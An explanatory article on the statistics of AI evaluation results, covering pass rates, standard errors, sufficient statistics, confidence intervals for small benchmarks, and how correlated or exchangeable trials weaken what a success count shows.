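# Whether pass rates and other summary statistics suffice for inference from evaluation results

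## Trials, pass rates and what is inferred from them

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives an AI system a set of tasks, scores its outputs and summarises the scores. When each score is a pass or a fail, the usual summary is the pass rate, which is the number of passes divided by the number of scored attempts. Developers use pass rates to compare models and decide which to deploy, and outsiders use them to judge how capable a system is. The pass rate leaves out most of what the evaluator recorded, such as which tasks the system passed and in what order. This missing detail is irrelevant to the quantity the evaluator wants to know in some evaluations and highly relevant in others, and statistical theory can be used to distinguish these cases fairly exactly.

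### How an evaluation runs

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Claude developer Anthropic, describes the parts of an evaluation. A task is one problem with fixed inputs and criteria for success. An attempt is one run of the system on one task. The system may write an answer directly or work through many steps, calling tools and changing files. The complete record of the attempt is its transcript. A grader, which may be a program, another language model or a person, then examines the transcript or the final state of the system's environment. For example, if an agent says it has booked a flight, the grader can check the database for the reservation. A trial is an attempt together with its scored outcome, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

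NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) is guidance on measuring advanced AI from a network of nine countries and the European Union. It defines an "evaluation protocol" as the full set of procedures for selecting tasks, formatting prompts, querying the model and scoring its outputs. It also recommends that evaluators state in advance what they are trying to measure, because that statement limits the claims they can later make. The interpretation of results is outside its scope.

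The same system can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a survey of the statistical literature on evaluations, attributes the variation to several causes, among them the random sampling by which a language model picks its words, small differences in hardware behaviour and randomness in the test environment. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* also notes that many evaluation pipelines treat the model as if it always gave the same answer. Evaluators who want to see the variation run several attempts per task, and they end up with a table of zeros and ones. In this invented example a system makes four attempts at each of five tasks:

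| Task | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Real tables have more dimensions. For example, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) records a 0 or 1 for every combination of system, benchmark, task, run and access method (programming interface or chat window).

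The example has 12 successes out of 20, a pass rate of 60%. A table of this size can contain 12 ones in 125,970 different ways, all of which give the same pass rate.

### Two reductions

It takes two separate steps to get from the transcripts to the 60%: grading each transcript as a pass or a fail, and then calculating the percentage that passed.

Grading can go wrong in ways that no later calculation can fix. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems from public Python projects, counts a solution as a pass only if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking any that already worked. A solution that fixes most of the problem therefore scores 0, the same as one that fixes none of it. Anthropic also describes a flight-booking task on which the grader failed its model Opus 4.5, even though the model had found a loophole in the airline's policy and so reached a better result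 for the customer than the task's author had foreseen.

Errors of this kind affect what a 1 or a 0 means. Even when every grade is right, there is a separate question of whether the success count keeps all the evidence in the table about the quantity of interest. We address that question here and take the grades as given.

### Bernoulli trials, likelihood and standard error

The simplest statistical model of such a table treats each entry as a Bernoulli trial, a random event with two possible outcomes. A pass has probability θ and a fail has probability 1 − θ, where θ is a parameter, a fixed but unknown quantity that governs how the data arise. Trials are independent if the outcome of one does not change the probabilities for any other. The probability of a sequence of outcomes is then the product of their separate probabilities.

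Suppose a system makes one attempt at each of 100 tasks and passes 60. If the trials are independent and have the same θ, the probability of the exact sequence of passes and fails is θ⁶⁰(1 − θ)⁴⁰. With the data held fixed, this expression is a function of θ called the likelihood. It ranks the possible values of θ by how probable each makes the observed outcomes. The likelihood is highest at θ = 0.6, where it is about 7.5 times as high as at 0.5 and about 9.6 times as high as at 0.7.

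A statistic is any quantity that one can compute from the data without knowing the parameter. Examples include the success count, the pass rate, the number of tasks with no passes and the length of the longest run of failures. A statistic is sufficient when, roughly, the rest of the data gives no further information about the parameter once the statistic is known.

A pass rate would come out somewhat differently if the evaluator ran everything again. Its standard error measures by how much: it is the standard deviation of the pass rate over imagined repetitions of the whole evaluation. The formula takes three steps to derive. A single outcome y is 0 or 1, so y² equals y, and the variance of y is θ − θ², or θ(1 − θ). Variances of independent outcomes add, which gives nθ(1 − θ) for the success count in n trials. Division of the count by n divides the variance by n², and the square root of the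 result is

standard error = √(θ(1 − θ)/n).

Since θ is unknown, evaluators substitute the observed pass rate. For 60 passes in 100 trials, the estimated standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. For 3 passes in 5 trials, also a 60% pass rate, it is 0.22. Readers therefore cannot judge a pass rate's precision from the pass rate alone. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the number of tasks and the standard error with every score.

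The second step relies on the outcomes being independent. If they tend to pass or fail together, the variance of their sum is greater than the sum of their variances, and 0.049 is too small.

### One percentage, two questions

An estimand is the quantity an evaluator wants to estimate, and a single pass rate can estimate more than one. *New Report*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in February 2026, distinguishes two. Benchmark accuracy is the expected pass rate on the benchmark's own tasks, while generalized accuracy is the expected pass rate over the wider population of tasks the benchmark is supposed to represent.

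If the 60 passes in 100 trials came from 100 programming problems, an evaluator might write, "On these 100 problems, the system succeeds 60% of the time." This is a claim about benchmark accuracy. The evaluator might instead write, "On programming problems of this kind, the system succeeds 60% of the time." This is a claim about generalized accuracy, which includes problems the system has not been shown. According to NIST, evaluators often fail to make clear which of the two they want to estimate, although the two require different calculations of uncertainty.

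The broader claim also needs more assumptions. Miller derives his formulas by assuming that the evaluator drew the tasks at random from a large, unseen "super-population" of tasks. Few benchmarks are built this way. Their authors collect problems from competitions, textbooks or code repositories, and which population those problems represent is to some extent a matter of judgement. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies the theory of test validity to machine learning, similarly distinguishes a model's error on the benchmark's own data from its expected error on new data. One of its conditions for inferring the second from the first is that the evaluation data be independent of the model. Training on the benchmark breaks that condition. A model that has memorised the answers to 100 problems has a high benchmark accuracy, but its accuracy on new problems may be much lower, and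 the table of zeros and ones may not show the difference.

### Small evaluations

Most published error bars on pass rates rely on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent observations from one distribution approximately follows a normal, bell-shaped curve. An evaluator can then calculate a 95% confidence interval by adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the pass rate. For 60 passes in 100 trials, the interval runs from 0.504 to 0.696. The "95%" means that if the procedure were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals should contain the true θ. The proportion that actually do is called the procedure's coverage.

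Miller recommends these intervals for evaluations with a large number of tasks, but many evaluations are small. Each AIME mathematics exam has 15 problems, and MLE-bench has 75 machine-learning competitions. Anthropic advises teams building their first evaluation to start with 20 to 50 tasks, reasoning that early changes to an agent have effects large enough to detect in a small sample.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested the normal approximation at such sizes. They used simulated data because checking coverage requires knowing the true θ. They drew 100 values of θ uniformly between 0 and 1, and for each value they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 trials). They repeated this with five random seeds. On every dataset they computed intervals by several methods, and they recorded how often each method's intervals contained the true θ.

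At 100 trials, the nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained θ only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer trials they did worse. Part of the reason is that when a system passes every task or fails every task, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point. After 20 passes out of 20, for example, the interval contains only a pass rate of 100%. When θ is uniform, as in this design, every success count from 0 to n is equally likely, so a fraction 2/(n + 1) of datasets are all passes or all fails. That is half of the datasets at 3 trials and 18% at 10, and in each of them the interval misses θ. Coverage at 10 trials therefore cannot exceed 82%, whatever the nominal level. At 100 trials, the same problem affects only 2% of datasets.

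The uniform spread of θ gives extreme values more weight than they would have in an evaluation of medium difficulty. The normal approximation introduces little error for 60 passes in 100 trials, but very strong systems on easy tasks, and weak systems on very hard ones, have pass rates close to 1 or 0. For example, a system with a true pass probability of 0.98 has about a 13% chance of passing all 100 tasks.

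Two alternatives performed well at every size. The Wilson score interval, a formula from 1927, contains the values of θ that are compatible with the observed count, using a standard error computed from each candidate θ instead of from the observed pass rate. The Bayesian alternative starts from a uniform distribution over θ and updates it on the data, which produces a beta distribution with parameters 1 plus the number of passes and 1 plus the number of fails. For 20 passes out of 20, both methods give a 95% interval with a lower end of about 0.84. For 60 out of 100, Wilson's interval runs from 0.502 to 0.691, almost the same as the normal interval.

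The Bayesian method had an advantage in the main experiment because Bowyer and colleagues drew the simulated θ from its starting distribution. When they drew θ from other distributions, the Bayesian intervals tended to be too wide at small sample sizes, erring on the side of caution, and the problem faded as the data grew. They accept that the normal approximation works for benchmarks with thousands of tasks, but decline to name a sample size at which it becomes safe. They recommend using the better methods at every sample size, which takes almost no extra effort.

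For independent trials with a common θ, all of these intervals can be computed from the success count and the number of trials. The failure on small evaluations comes from the approximation, so a better formula fixes it without the full table. This fix no longer works when the trials are not independent. In a further simulation with groups of related tasks, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups, using the separate count for each, had the right coverage at all sizes.

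### When the count is enough

Whether the count suffices depends first on what the evaluator wants to estimate. In the table of five tasks, an evaluator can estimate the average pass probability from the 12 passes and the number of trials. To learn whether the system cannot do some tasks at all, the evaluator needs the row for each task, because the evaluator cannot tell from the total of 12 that task E had no passes.

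Whether the pass rate suffices also depends on the statistical model, meaning what the evaluator assumes about how the probabilities of the outcomes are related. If all 20 trials are independent and share one θ, the position of the ones in the table is irrelevant to θ. If each task has its own pass probability, the pattern across the rows is evidence of how widely those probabilities vary, which affects how much the pass rate might change on a new set of tasks.

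Finally, what can be inferred from a pass rate depends on who chose the tasks, by what rule, and when the testing stopped. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows how large such effects can be. It uses a school mathematics benchmark in which each template produces many problems by changing names and numbers. Qiu repeatedly assembled evaluations of 100 problems and measured how much a small model's score varied between them. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 when there were 10 templates with 10 problems from each. Confidence intervals that treated the problems as independent were about 13 to 14 points wide in both cases.

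## Sufficient statistics and the success count

The claim that a success count can replace the full table of outcomes has an exact meaning in statistics, and a short proof when the trials are independent and share a pass probability θ. The same proof shows that the count cannot be used to test those assumptions.

### Fisher's definition

The statistician Ronald Fisher came to the idea of sufficiency in 1920, while comparing two formulas for estimating the standard deviation of a normal distribution. One uses the average size of the deviations from the mean, and the other uses the average of their squares. Both approach the right value as the sample grows, but the first requires about 14% more observations to be as precise as the second. Fisher also proved the stronger result that once the average of the squares is known, the average size of the deviations adds no information about the standard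 deviation.

Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, turned this result into a general criterion. He described the object of statistical methods as "the reduction of data", which means replacing many observations with a few quantities. He called a statistic sufficient if it summarises "the whole of the relevant information supplied by the sample". Formally, a statistic T is sufficient for θ if, among samples with the same value of T, the distribution of any other statistic from the sample does not depend on θ.

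Modern textbooks apply the condition to the data as a whole. Penn State's *Lesson 24*, part of an online statistics course, defines a statistic T as sufficient for θ if the conditional distribution of the data, given T, does not depend on θ. The reasoning is that data are evidence about θ only to the extent that they are more probable under some values of θ than under others. If T is sufficient, then once an analyst knows T, each record compatible with it has the same probability for every value of θ, so learning which record occurred cannot favour one value over another.

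### The proof for pass-or-fail trials

Suppose a system makes three attempts at a task and passes two. The failure can come first, second or last, and each of these orders has probability θ²(1 − θ). The probability of two passes in any order is therefore 3θ²(1 − θ). Dividing the first probability by the second shows that, given two passes, each order has probability 1/3, whether θ is 0.1 or 0.9.

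The general case works in the same way. Let s be the number of passes in n trials, and let C(n, s) be the number of ways to place s passes among n positions. Any particular order with s passes has probability θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ, and there are C(n, s) such orders, so

P(order | s passes) = θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ / [C(n, s) θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ] = 1/C(n, s).

The parameter cancels, so the count is sufficient. For the table of five tasks with 12 passes in 20 trials, each of the 125,970 possible arrangements has the same conditional probability, whatever the value of θ.

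Kempthorne (2015) points out in the lecture slides *Sufficiency* that someone who has only the count can generate an artificial record by choosing one of the C(n, s) orders at random, without knowing θ. Over repeated evaluations, the artificial records have the same distribution as the real ones, so any method of estimating θ from the full record would perform just as well on the artificial record.

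Working out a conditional distribution is often laborious, and the factorization theorem avoids it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Sufficiency* (2016) credits the theorem to Fisher and Jerzy Neyman. It states that T is sufficient if and only if the probability of the data x splits into two factors,

P(x; θ) = g(T(x), θ) × h(x),

where g involves the data only through T, and h does not involve θ.

The online textbook chapter *Sufficient statistics* proves the theorem for discrete data such as passes and fails. If T is sufficient, the probability of x is the probability of the observed value of T times the conditional probability of x given that value. The conditional probability does not depend on θ, by definition, so it can serve as h. For the converse, suppose the probability of x splits into g and h. Summing it over all records with the same value of T gives the probability of that value, which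 is g times the sum of the h's. Dividing the probability of x by this total cancels g, so the conditional probability of x given T does not depend on θ.

For n pass-or-fail trials, the probability of the record is θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ. This depends on the outcomes only through s, so g is the whole expression and h is 1.

### Minimal sufficiency

A sufficient statistic need not be short. The complete sequence of outcomes is sufficient for θ because it leaves nothing out. The number of passes in the first ten trials and the number in the last ten are together sufficient too. A sufficient statistic is minimal if an analyst can calculate it from every other sufficient statistic, so it can't be reduced further without losing information about θ.

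A statistic sorts all possible records into groups that share a value. Twenty trials have 1,048,576 possible records, and the success count sorts them into 21 groups, from no passes to 20. Minimal sufficiency requires two records to fall in the same group exactly when the ratio of their likelihoods does not depend on θ. For one record with s passes and another with r passes, out of the same number of trials, that ratio is

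[θ/(1 − θ)]ˢ⁻ʳ,

which is constant only if s = r. The success count is therefore minimal sufficient. Merging any two of its groups, for instance by reporting 15 and 16 passes as "about three quarters", discards some evidence about θ.

Penn State also notes that a one-to-one function of a sufficient statistic is sufficient. When n is fixed and known, the pass rate s/n is a one-to-one function of the success count s, so the two are interchangeable.

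### What "no information lost" means

Sufficiency can be defined precisely in several ways, which agree for the success count. The likelihood based on the full sequence is θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ, and the one based on the count alone is the same expression multiplied by C(n, s), which does not involve θ. Both likelihoods therefore peak at the same point and give the same ratio for any two values of θ. A Bayesian who starts from a given prior reaches the same conclusion about θ from either. The further claim that two records with equal counts provide the same evidence about θ, known as the sufficiency principle, is a premise and not a theorem.

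Fisher information measures how sharply the data can be expected to separate neighbouring values of θ. It is the average curvature of the logarithm of the likelihood, with the sign reversed so that a sharper peak has a higher value. For n trials the logarithm is s log θ + (n − s) log(1 − θ), and differentiating it twice and reversing the sign gives

s/θ² + (n − s)/(1 − θ)².

The expected number of passes is nθ, and the expected number of fails is n(1 − θ). Substituting these gives the information, n/θ + n/(1 − θ), or n/(θ(1 − θ)). Fisher made this calculation in 1922 and took the reciprocal, θ(1 − θ)/n, as the variance of the observed proportion. The square root of this variance is the standard error derived earlier. The extra factor C(n, s) in the likelihood of the count disappears when we differentiate the log-likelihood, so the count has the same information as the full sequence.

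A summary coarser than the success count can retain less information about θ. If an evaluator runs five attempts and publishes only whether most of them passed, the report retains 70% of the Fisher information in the count at θ = 0.5. At θ = 0.9 it retains about 13%, because nearly every evaluation of such a system gives the same result.

The Rao–Blackwell theorem expresses the point in terms of estimators. An estimator is a rule for calculating a guess at θ from the data. Start with any estimator E, and replace its value by its average over all records that have the observed value of the sufficient statistic. The new estimator E* has a mean squared error no larger than that of E, whatever θ is. The two errors are related by

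mean squared error of E = mean squared error of E* + average of (E − E*)²,

so averaging helps unless E and E* are already identical. Sufficiency makes the averaging possible. If the conditional distribution involved θ, an evaluator could not calculate E* without already knowing the quantity to be estimated.

A crude estimator of θ is the outcome of the first trial alone, 1 if it passed and 0 if it failed. Given s passes in n trials, the first trial is a pass in a fraction s/n of the equally likely orders, so averaging the estimator over those orders gives the pass rate, s/n. This reduces the variance from θ(1 − θ) to θ(1 − θ)/n. Under this model, giving some trials more weight than others only adds noise. For example, if an evaluator with 20 trials gives the first ten double weight, the estimate's variance is 11% higher than the pass rate's, and averaging over the orders again gives the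 pass rate.

### Why a pass rate needs its number of trials

The pass rate is interchangeable with the count only for readers who know n. The likelihood is highest at θ = 0.6 for both 3 passes in 5 trials and 60 in 100, but it falls away from that peak much faster for 60 in 100. The table shows the ratio of the likelihood at 0.6 to the likelihood at some other values of θ.

| Alternative value of θ | 3 passes in 5 | 60 passes in 100 |
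|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.6 | about 219 million |
| 0.5 | 1.11 | 7.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.12 | 9.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.7 | about 35,000 |

Each entry in the right-hand column is the corresponding entry in the middle column raised to the 20th power, because 60 passes in 100 trials is 20 times as many passes and trials as 3 in 5. Three passes in 5 trials barely separate a system that passes 30% of the time from one that passes 60% of the time, while 60 passes in 100 trials rule out 30% for practical purposes. No calculation from "60%" alone can recover that difference, so the rate without n is not sufficient.

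### Sufficient does not mean enough

A statistic can be sufficient for θ and still leave θ very uncertain, whereas "sufficient evidence" in everyday speech means evidence strong enough to settle a question. After a single trial, the outcome is a sufficient statistic for θ, but we learn very little about θ from it. After 3 passes in 5 trials, the 95% Wilson interval for θ runs from 0.23 to 0.88, and knowing the order of the outcomes would not narrow it.

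Suppose a company will deploy a system only if it fails at most once in 1,000 attempts, and an evaluator reports 100 passes in 100 trials. A system that fails once in 1,000 attempts would pass all 100 trials about 90% of the time, and one that fails once in 100 would do so about 37% of the time. The count contains all the evidence about θ in those 100 outcomes, but that evidence is weak, with a likelihood ratio of only 2.5. A more detailed report of the same passes would add no evidence about θ, whereas 1,000 passes in 1,000 trials would raise the ratio to about 8,500.

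Sufficiency is also relative to a parameter. *Sufficient statistics* points out that a statistic sufficient for θ is sufficient for any function of θ. Under the model of independent trials, the count therefore suffices for the odds of a pass, θ/(1 − θ), or for the probability that the next three attempts all pass, θ³. The count does not help determine whether the model holds.

### The order of the outcomes as a test of the model

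Suppose a system makes 20 attempts at tasks of similar difficulty and passes 10. If the trials are independent with a common pass probability θ, the C(20, 10) = 184,756 possible orders are equally likely. If the evaluator finds ten passes followed by ten fails, the result is one of only two orders that completely separate the passes from the fails. Under these assumptions, the probability of getting either order is 2/184,756, or about 1 in 92,000.

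An evaluation might produce such a record for many ordinary reasons. The developer may have updated the model halfway through, or a software tool the agent depends on may have stopped working after the tenth attempt. The 50% pass rate then describes neither half of the evaluation.

When θ is free to vary, no single count can conflict with the model, because any count s is the most probable result when θ = s/n. The order of successes and failures can conflict with the model, because its distribution given the count is known exactly, whatever the value of θ. Mayo (2018), in *More Auditing*, a chapter on checking statistical models, uses this example to illustrate the statistician David Cox's principle that the information in the data divides into a part for assessing the parameters and a part for criticising the model.

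For a less extreme record, an evaluator needs a rule for what counts as a departure. A common one uses the number of runs, which are unbroken stretches of passes or of fails. Ten passes and ten fails form 11 runs on average when all orders are equally likely. Of the 184,756 possible orders, 3,422 (1.9%) have six runs or fewer. An evaluator who finds six runs therefore has some evidence that outcomes cluster in time, without having to estimate θ.

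The evaluator should choose the rule before looking at the outcomes. Any particular order, including a mixed one, has a probability of 1 in 184,756, so a low probability alone is not evidence against the model. The neatly divided order is suspicious because a change halfway through would make it far more probable. In *An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics*, Box (1982) warned that people can find some pattern in almost any set of data and regarded formal significance tests as the necessary check on that ability.

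Tests of order cannot detect every failure of the model either, because trials can be correlated even when every ordering of their outcomes is equally likely (exchangeability).

### Box's two factors

George Box gave the division between estimation and criticism a general form in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness* (1980). He treated a model as a joint probability distribution for the data y and the parameter θ, under a set of assumptions A that includes a prior distribution for θ. This joint distribution factors as

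p(y, θ | A) = p(θ | y, A) × p(y | A).

The factor p(θ | y, A) is the posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each possible value of θ given the data. Box used it for estimation. The factor p(y | A) is the predictive distribution, which gives the probability of each possible dataset if the assumptions are true. An analyst can calculate it before collecting any data by averaging over the prior. Box used it for criticism. If the observed data have an unusually low predictive probability compared with other possible data, the assumptions are in doubt.

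Box's 1982 paper illustrates the method with ten pass-or-fail trials and a prior for θ that has a mean of 0.2 and about the weight of 20 earlier trials. With 3 successes, the predictive probability is 0.17 and the posterior mean is 0.23, so the data and the assumptions fit well. With 8 successes, the posterior mean is 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.09, and nothing in the posterior distribution shows that anything is wrong. But the predictive probability of 8 or more successes was only 0.0013, so either the prior was badly mistaken or something very unlikely has happened. Box concluded that the posterior distribution cannot provide any information about whether the model is adequate.

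Sufficiency refines this division. For a full record of passes and fails, the predictive probability is itself a product: the predictive probability of the count, multiplied by 1/C(n, s) for the order. The joint distribution then has three factors,

p(θ | s, A) × p(s | A) × 1/C(n, s).

An evaluator can use the posterior to estimate θ and compare the success count with its predictive distribution to check the prior. The evaluator can also check whether the trials are independent and share one θ by comparing the order of passes and failures with a uniform distribution over possible orders. This last check does not depend on the prior.

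Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, carried out the corresponding analysis for the normal distribution, for which the sample mean and variance are sufficient. Their test of the model uses the standardised residuals, which are the observations' deviations from their mean divided by their standard deviation. In a textbook example with ten observations, they found no conflict between the prior and the sample mean or variance, but they could not check the residuals because the textbook printed only the sufficient statistics. Readers of an evaluation report that contains only a success count likewise cannot test the statistical model.

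Some Bayesians would skip a separate stage of criticism and instead list the possible models, give each a prior probability and use the data to choose among them. As Mayo recounts, Box replied that this works only if the right model is on the list. If three models receive posterior probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, the third looks secure, but a fourth that nobody considered could be a thousand times more probable than the third. A significance test on the order of the outcomes requires no such list. It can show that independence with a common θ is untenable before anyone has proposed a replacement, although the evaluator must still find one.

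### If no model is exactly true

A statistic is sufficient only under a particular model, and few evaluators believe their model is exactly right. Some statisticians have concluded that sufficiency has little practical value, a concern Stephen Stigler recorded in his 1973 history of the concept.

Fisher's own paper contains an example that supports them. Lines drawn at random through a fixed point cross a given straight line at points that follow a symmetrical, single-peaked curve, which looks broadly like a normal curve. The sample mean is sufficient for the centre of a normal curve of known width, but for Fisher's curve the mean of 100 points is no more accurate than a single point. The median works reasonably well, but no summary much shorter than the full sorted list of points is sufficient for the centre. An analyst who assumed a normal distribution and kept only the mean would lose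 nearly all the information the points held about the centre.

Pass-or-fail data are less exposed to this danger because an outcome that can only be 0 or 1 always has a Bernoulli distribution. If the trials are independent but differ in their pass probabilities, the pass rate still estimates the average of those probabilities. Only the assumptions of independence and a common θ can fail, and they do in practice, as in Qiu's experiment with templates. An evaluator who assumed independence there and kept only the count could not have detected the failure.

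In *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*, Box (1979) observed that an empirical procedure implies a model even when nobody has stated it, and that stating the model's assumptions is often very valuable. Evaluators who publish a pass rate with the usual standard error have assumed independent trials, whether or not they say so. Mayo adds that a strictly false model can still be adequate for a particular problem, provided the analyst can tell where it fails.

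The better reply to the objection is that sufficiency identifies what an evaluator needs to keep under each model that might be true. For the earlier table of five tasks with four attempts at each, different assumptions about the pass probability lead to different minimal summaries:

| Assumption about the pass probability | Sufficient summary | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Same in every trial | Total passes and trials | 12 of 20 |
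| Differs between tasks | Passes on each task | 4, 3, 3, 2 and 0 of 4 |
| Differs between first, second, third and fourth attempts | Passes at each attempt number | 3, 3, 2 and 4 of 5 |
| Depends on the previous outcome on the same task | Passes on first attempts, after a pass and after a fail | 3 of 5, 5 of 8 and 4 of 7 |

Each entry follows from the factorization theorem. If tasks differ, for example, the likelihood is a product of terms that each involve only one task's count. A reader can calculate the total of 12 from any of the longer summaries, but cannot recover any of them from the total, or the passes at each attempt number from the passes on each task. An evaluator who is unsure which assumption holds should therefore publish data that are sufficient under all of them, and the simplest choice here is the table itself.

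This advice differs from the usual textbook presentation. *Sufficient statistics* says that once the value of a sufficient statistic is known, "we could safely destroy" the sample, and notes that this saves storage for very large datasets. That is correct for an analyst who wants only the parameter and is certain of the model. Fisher was more cautious, writing that statisticians can discover the true form of variation in different kinds of work only if researchers record their data in full, however they later analyse them. The storage saving is also small in AI evaluations, since the outcomes of ten attempts at each of 10,000 tasks fit into 12.5 kilobytes.

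## Exchangeable and correlated trials

The proof that the success count is sufficient assumed independent trials, but attempts in a real evaluation often pass or fail together, since they may share a server, a software environment or an unannounced version of the model. The count can still be sufficient when trials are correlated, but it can be far weaker evidence than it would be if the trials were independent, and an evaluator cannot tell from the count alone how much weaker.

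### Exchangeability and independence

Trials are exchangeable if reordering their outcomes leaves the joint probability unchanged. For three trials with two passes, the records 110, 101 and 011 then have the same probability. Independence is a stronger condition.

Independent trials with a common θ are exchangeable, because the probability of a record of n trials, θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ, depends only on the number of passes s. But exchangeable trials need not be independent. Suppose a provider is testing two versions of a model, one that passes with probability 0.9 and another that passes with probability 0.3, and assigns each customer to one of them by a coin toss. All of an evaluator's attempts go to the same version, and the evaluator does not know which.

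For this evaluator, the first attempt passes with probability 0.6. Two passes in a row have probability (0.81 + 0.09)/2 = 0.45, whereas independent attempts would give 0.36. After one pass, the probability of another rises to 0.75, because the evaluator is now more likely to have the better version. The attempts are therefore dependent. But a pass followed by a fail has probability (0.09 + 0.21)/2 = 0.15, and so does a fail followed by a pass. Reordering a longer record also leaves its probability unchanged, so the attempts are exchangeable.

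For two pass-or-fail outcomes that each have pass probability μ, the correlation is

ρ = (P(both pass) − μ²) / (μ(1 − μ)).

Here it is 0.09/0.24, or 0.375. It is the same for the first and second attempts as for the first and hundredth.

### De Finetti's theorem

The example mixes two sequences of independent trials. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence of passes and fails is a mixture of this kind, though it may involve more than two values of θ. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, review the theorem and its later extensions. If every finite stretch of the sequence is exchangeable, there is exactly one probability distribution F on the interval from 0 to 1 such that

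P(a record with s passes in n trials) = ∫ θˢ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˢ dF(θ).

The trials thus behave as if a θ were first drawn at random from F and each trial then succeeded independently with probability θ. In the example, F gives 0.9 and 0.3 probability one half each. Bayesian statisticians have valued the theorem because it derives the unknown θ, and a prior distribution for it, from a judgement about observable outcomes. Anyone who judges that order doesn't matter in an infinite series of trials must assign probabilities as if such a θ existed.

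The theorem fails for finite sequences. For example, suppose an urn holds one ball marked "pass" and one marked "fail", and you draw both without replacement. Pass-then-fail and fail-then-pass each have probability 1/2, so the two draws are exchangeable. If they were a mixture of independent trials, the probability of two passes would be the average of θ² over F. That probability is 0, so θ would have to be 0 with certainty. The probability of two fails is also 0, so the average of (1 − θ)² would be 0 and θ would have to be 1 with certainty. No distribution F satisfies both conditions. Gavalakis and colleagues credit this example to the statistician Persi Diaconis.

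The correlation between the two draws from the urn also shows the failure. It is −1, but in a mixture the covariance of two outcomes equals the variance of θ, which cannot be negative.

Running a random subset of a benchmark can introduce a slight correlation between outcomes. Suppose a system always gives the same answer to the same task and would pass 300 of 500 tasks. If an evaluator draws 100 of the 500 tasks at random without replacement, each pass makes later passes slightly less likely. The outcomes are exchangeable, and any two have a correlation of −1/499.

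Diaconis and David Freedman showed in 1980 that the theorem nearly holds for a short stretch of a long exchangeable sequence. For the first k outcomes of an exchangeable pass-or-fail sequence of length n, some mixture of independent trials gives every event a probability within 2k/n of the correct one. This bound is 0.002 for 10 outcomes out of 10,000, but 0.4 for 100 tasks out of 500, which is too loose to be useful.

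### Why the count is still sufficient

The count is sufficient under every exchangeable model of pass-or-fail trials, and the proof needs neither independence nor de Finetti's theorem. Let φ stand for all the unknown parameters of the model, including any correlation. Exchangeability means that every record with s passes in n trials has the same probability, which we can write as q(s, φ). There are C(n, s) such records, so the probability of s passes in any order is C(n, s) q(s, φ), and

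P(order | s passes) = q(s, φ) / [C(n, s) q(s, φ)] = 1/C(n, s).

The parameters cancel, exactly as they did for independent trials. The argument covers the two-ball urn as well, since it uses only finite sequences.

The order of exchangeable outcomes therefore contains no evidence about their correlation. In the example of the two model versions, 90 passes in 100 attempts would be strong evidence for the better version, but the positions of the ten fails would add nothing. A test based on runs of passes or fails therefore cannot detect this kind of correlation.

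The proof requires every trial to be exchangeable with every other, and trials that fall into groups do not meet that condition. Suppose a system makes two attempts at each of two tasks, and both attempts at a task always have the same outcome. The system could pass both attempts at the first task and fail both at the second, but it could not pass only the first attempt at each task. Both records contain two passes, so the total omits evidence about the correlation between attempts at the same task. The separate pass counts for each group are sufficient if the groups are independent and the trials within each group are exchangeable.

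### What a single count leaves unknown

The beta-binomial model is a common way to describe correlated trials. Each group of trials has its own pass probability θ, which comes from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. Given θ, the trials in the group are independent. If the beta distribution has parameters a and b, then the mean pass probability and the intraclass correlation, which is the correlation between two outcomes from the same group, are

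μ = a/(a + b) and ρ = 1/(a + b + 1).

Every group has nearly the same θ when ρ is near 0, but as ρ approaches 1, θ is almost always close to 0 or 1, so nearly every group is all passes or all fails.

The same model arises from Pólya's urn, in which drawing a colour makes that colour more likely on the next draw. *Some arithmetic properties of Pólya's urn* (2021) derives the beta distribution from de Finetti's theorem. Consider an urn that starts with 3 pass balls and 2 fail balls, where each drawn ball goes back with another of the same kind. Pass, pass, fail has probability 3/5 × 4/6 × 2/7, and fail, pass, pass has probability 2/5 × 3/6 × 4/7. These are equal because the denominators match and the numerators differ only in order. The outcomes are exchangeable even though they are correlated, with ρ = 1/6.

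Suppose an evaluator has one group of 100 trials with 60 passes. If ρ is 0, the likelihood ratio between means of 0.6 and 0.3 is still about 219 million. If ρ is 0.5, the ratio is only about 1.3. The evaluator can then estimate this group's θ quite precisely, but has only one draw from the distribution of θ, which is weak evidence about that distribution's mean.

Estimating ρ from the same count does not solve the problem. Under a beta-binomial model, the probability of 60 passes is an average of its probabilities under different values of θ. This average cannot exceed the largest of those probabilities, which occurs at θ = 0.6. The best-fitting model therefore has μ = 0.6 and ρ = 0 whatever the true correlation, and it gives the standard error for independent trials.

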